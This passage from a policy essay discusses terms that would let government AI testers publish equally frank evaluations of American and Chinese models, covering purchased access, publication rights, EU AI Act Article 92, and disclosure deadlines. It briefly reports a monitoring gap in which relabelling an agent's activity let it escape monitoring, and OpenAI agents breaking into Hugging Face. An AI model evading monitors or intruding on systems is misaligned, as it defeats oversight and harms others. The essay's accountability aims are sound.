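If Uren is right about the quality of American open-weight models, the true share may be near the top of the table, and we can infer almost nothing from CAISI's choices. If CAISI should also have considered how many people download a model, gpt-oss makes a higher share more reasonable. The calculation treats the four choices as independent. This probably overstates the evidence, because a tester that has just evaluated one Chinese model has the data and methods ready for the next.

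The Chinese closed cell contributes even less, because its only case was probably a model that the institutes bought. The strongest evidence for the mandate explanation is that CAISI followed its written instructions closely and that full American evaluations stopped after the change of government. The strongest evidence against the access explanation is that UK AISI is willing to criticise models it borrows. One CAISI report on Nemotron would add more than several more on DeepSeek, because under both explanations we would expect CAISI to be frank about DeepSeek.

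## What terms would let testers be equally open about both?

A tester may hold back because a law or contract requires secrecy, because the developer wants a draft changed, because the tester fears losing access to the next model, or because its own government has told it to. No single arrangement deals with all of these reasons. The table shows what four possible arrangements would do.

| Arrangement | Secrecy rules | Developer's edits | Fear of losing access | Government orders |
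|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing released models as a customer | Mostly removed | Removed | Mostly removed | Remain |
| A written right to publish | Reduced | Limited | Remains | Remain |
| Access required by law | Remain | Reduced | Removed | Remain |
| One reporting form for every model | Remain | Easier to see | Remains | Easier to see |

The last column hardly changes, because a company can't protect a tester from the tester's own government. That would take a law requiring publication.

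### Buying access like any other customer

Consumer Reports, the American product-testing magazine, buys the products it rates from ordinary shops without telling the manufacturers. It may rent a new car from the maker for an early look, but it buys its own before giving a rating. Government testers could likewise use borrowed models for early warnings and bought ones for published verdicts. The Government Accountability Office has already tested chatbots without telling their developers.

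A developer could try to prevent this through its terms of service, as database companies did. In 1983, David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published speed tests of several database systems, and Oracle's did badly. Oracle's chief, Larry Ellison, reportedly tried to get DeWitt fired. Oracle then added a term to its licence that forbade customers to publish benchmark results without its permission, and competitors copied it. People still call such terms DeWitt clauses. But in 2003 a New York court stopped the software company Network Associates from using one, and in 2021 the data company Databricks dropped its own.

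The terms OpenAI and Anthropic offer American agencies don't seem to ban publishing benchmark results. OpenAI's services agreement for government customers, in a version dated April 30, 2026, has no such ban in its clauses on use, confidentiality or publicity. The customer owns the model's answers, so a tester can publish them. The confidentiality clause excludes anything the customer develops independently, which should cover a failure rate that the tester measured itself. Anthropic's terms for federal buyers forbid using the service to build a competing product, reverse engineering it or duplicating it, but publishing a test report involves none of these.

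The cloud companies that sell access to these models also set terms. Amazon Web Services, which offers Claude, has long had a milder version of the DeWitt clause. Customers may publish benchmark results if they also disclose everything needed to repeat the test. That requirement would be awkward for CAISI, which keeps some of its benchmarks private.

Two other clauses in OpenAI's government agreement could restrict testers. One forbids each party to put the other's name on its website without written permission. Companies usually write such clauses to prevent false endorsements, but read literally, this one would require CAISI to get OpenAI's permission before naming it in an online report. The other forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", which is what a jailbreak test tries to do.

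OpenAI has less power to punish a government customer for this than a private one. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's ordinary business agreement lets the company suspend any customer who violates the agreement or its policies. A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Under the government agreement, OpenAI can suspend the service only to comply with the law or to prevent or end a "Security Emergency", and it must keep providing the service while a dispute is pending. OpenAI also promises not to train its models on the customer's prompts without explicit permission, which makes it safer to send private test questions.

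A tester could deal with both clauses by negotiating a safe harbour, a written promise that the company won't sue the tester or close its account for honest testing. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided testers follow established best practices.

Buying access would remove most of the secrecy problem, because the developer would have told the tester little in confidence. The tester could still lose its account, but that would be a much smaller loss than losing early access to every future model. Buying access also wouldn't cost much, since even a successful attack on UK AISI's hardest simulated network typically cost a few hundred dollars.

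The tester would still have access to a model only after release and with its filters on. Those are the right conditions for testing a product's safeguards, the subject on which CAISI has published least about American models. CAISI could fill much of that gap without special access from the developers.

### A written right to publish

Testers still have to borrow unreleased models and versions without filters. The agreement for each loan could state who controls the report.

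Some of the most detailed proposals concern private evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses arrangements in which outside evaluators work in a developer's offices with access like that of its own staff. It recommends that evaluators show the developer each report before publishing it, and that the developer have a limited time to point out factual errors and ask for sensitive details to be removed. The evaluator would keep control of the text and state whether any removal affected its conclusions. The report could include any remaining disagreement between the two.

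A developer could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar rules for removals.

"Commercially sensitive" is the weak point in that list, because almost any bad result could cost a company sales. A government agreement could prevent disputes by listing what the phrase covers, such as a model's architecture, its training methods and unannounced products. It should also set a deadline, perhaps 20 working days, after which the tester may publish whether or not the developer has replied. Otherwise, a developer could delay a report until its findings were no longer relevant.

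In the earlier example of a filter that checks only one message at a time, these terms would let the developer remove the explanation, because it reveals the filter's design, but not the finding that the attack worked in 60 of 100 attempts. The tester would state in the report that it had left out a technical detail at the developer's request and that the omission did not affect the failure rate.

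Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already accepted something close to this. According to Charnock and colleagues, they gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval. METR revealed an embarrassing flaw in Anthropic's monitoring, which covered only activity labelled as coming from its coding tool, Claude Code. Changing one setting relabelled an AI agent's activity, so the monitoring missed it entirely. But the report also omitted some supporting context without marking each omission.

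OpenAI kept much broader rights when METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated how its agents had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. It could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms, but the investigators explained how significant the removals were. Exchanging drafts also improved their work, because OpenAI agreed to two extra visits so that they could address limitations in earlier versions of the report. The investigation grew from two planned days on site to six.

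For CAISI, a written right to publish should also remove much of the doubt about the Trade Secrets Act, because a company can hardly claim that a test result is confidential after agreeing in advance to its release. The agreement wouldn't affect classified results, though, or oblige the developer to lend its next model. A developer that disliked the report could comply with every clause and then quietly decline to renew the arrangement.

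Charnock and colleagues also consider an exit clause to attract reluctant developers. The developer could block publication of the findings, but the evaluator would still disclose whose systems it had examined, when and why. This is a large concession, since companies would be most likely to use the clause when the findings were bad. It would still improve on CAISI's current practice. If CAISI had made such a disclosure for each of its more than 40 evaluations after the model's release, the public would know how many concerned American models and which companies had blocked a report.

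### Access that a company can't refuse

A law can remove the threat of withdrawal. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate general-purpose AI models when the documents it has requested are not enough to show whether a developer is complying with the Act, or to investigate serious risks from the most capable models. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

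The rule applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, so OpenAI and Moonshot have the same duty. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has used Article 92 to evaluate a model since then, and an evaluation could go on for months before outsiders heard about it.

In the earlier rule for deciding when to publish, compulsory access brings the chance of losing future access close to zero. But Article 78 of the same Act requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in that work. It specifically protects trade secrets, source code, inspections and investigations, and national security. Unlike Exemption 4 of the American information law, it isn't limited to information supplied by someone outside the government, so it could cover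 a test result.

The Commission could probably still publish some results once an investigation was over, such as the failure rate of a safeguard on a product already on sale, which is not obviously a trade secret. But Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish anything. An AI Office that preferred to settle problems privately with developers could become as quiet as CAISI, even without the fear of losing access.

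Developers also help testers less when access is compulsory. METR found that some weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of the company's systems. A developer that cooperates only because it has to may answer testers' questions and volunteer nothing. Companies might also delay launching models in Europe to avoid compulsory access. And because the Act regulates models that companies put on the market, Article 92 is of doubtful use before release, when testers most need access from the developer.

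The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models partly supports earlier testing. It asks developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. In their paper on dangerous-capability tests, Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a significant jump in abilities might call for grey-box access. They suggest white-box access for cases such as a step-change in abilities or a release decision that depends on the test results. Neither the code nor these suggestions give CAISI or UK AISI any power of their own.

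### One form for every model

A tester who is free to publish everything can still treat two models differently by asking different questions about them. A standard form for every released model, domestic or foreign, would make this harder. Testers would report the same facts about each model, test them all with the same safeguards setting, and name every model in the comparison.

To show what such a form could reveal, the table below fills one in with findings from the joint UK AISI and CAISI report on Kimi K3. An empty cell means the institutes have not published the answer. The table lists Kimi K3's scores as those of the public version. The institutes probably tested that version, since they report on how its safeguards behaved.

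| Question | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Kimi K3 | |
| How did the testers get it? | | |
| Whose computers ran it? | | |
| ExploitBench score, public version | 32.2% | |
| ExploitBench score, filters off | | 76.2%, pooled |
| Average step on The Last Ones, public version | 17 of 32 | |
| Average step on The Last Ones, filters off | | 28.5 of 32, pooled |
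| Did the public version's safeguards stop the attacks? | No | |
| Can users remove the safeguards? | Yes, with the weights | No |
| Did the developer see a draft? | | |
| What did the testers leave out, and why? | | |

No row of test scores has a number in both columns. The most important missing scores are for the public versions of the American models, which the institutes could have tested by opening ordinary accounts.

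The row on removing safeguards rightly favours the closed American models. CAISI noted in its GLM-5.2 report that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist jailbreaks. A fair form should record this weakness for all open-weight models, including American ones such as gpt-oss.

A form also needs an expiry rule. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit reports follow a standard structure and that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, so that it lapses when those conditions change. The Kimi K3 findings describe the model before its weights were public. A reader in August would have needed to know that, because by then anyone could download and alter the model.

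Filling in the whole form would be more work for testers, who would have to run each closed model twice, with and without its filters. Some developers might refuse to provide a model if the tester planned to name it beside a competitor's. The tester could then leave the rows for the unfiltered model empty, explain why, and use an ordinary account to fill in the rows for the public version.

Testers would also need a rule for choosing which models to report on. Without one, CAISI could fill in the form carefully for ten Chinese models and never for an American one. The rule would have to ignore nationality, for example by requiring a report on every model that passes a set level of capability or number of downloads.

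Governments could agree on such a form through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI announced on July 23 that the network had met in Seoul to continue work on best practice in testing. A shared form would make it easier to notice when an institute leaves the same cells empty for every company from its own country. But it could not make the institute fill them in, and an institute ordered to publish nothing would not use the form at all.

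### Would publicity cost testers their early access?

The main objection to this openness is that it could make the public less safe. Developers may lend unreleased models because the results stay private. If they expected every failure to become public, they might lend fewer models, or only the ones they expected to do well. Charnock and colleagues see this danger of selective lending in any assessment that happens only when the developer chooses. Publishing a weakness before the developer has fixed it would also help attackers.

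The first part of the objection is plausible but may be overstated. Four large developers let METR publish without their approval, and OpenAI has continued to lend models to UK AISI after critical reports. The second part is a good argument for delaying publication, which software security researchers have long done. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. If the maker fixes it in time, the team generally waits another 30 days before releasing the technical details. In 2025 it also began announcing the affected product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw.

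AI testers could adopt a similar timetable. They would tell the developer at once, announce after the model's release that they had reported a problem, and publish the failure rate when the deadline passed. They could keep the prompts that caused the failure private for longer.

A fixed timetable would also make a tester less vulnerable to pressure. When the tester decides case by case, a developer can treat each publication as a hostile act and ask for one more delay. A deadline that applies to every developer makes publication routine, which gives developers less reason to punish it. Delay also makes a finding less useful to the public, so it helps a tester that fears retaliation only if the risk of retaliation falls by a larger proportion than the value of publishing.

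AI models go out of date much faster than most software, which limits how long testers can wait to publish. UK AISI published its findings about GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on September 28, 2026. If it had waited another 90 days, the report would have appeared on December 27, nearly six weeks after the successor model went on sale. Thirty days might be a better limit for a failure in a widely used product.

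Unlike many software bugs, some weaknesses also have no complete fix. A developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave many similar ones working. If testers had to wait for a full repair, a finding could stay private indefinitely, so the deadline has to apply whether or not the developer has solved the problem.

The developer of an open-weight model can fix its own hosted service but not the copies people have already downloaded. Delaying publication of a flaw therefore does less good than it does with a closed model, though it would still protect the service's customers. Equal treatment would mean giving Moonshot or Z.ai the same private warning as OpenAI and the same number of days before publication, and American officials might find that harder to accept than anything they asked of American companies.
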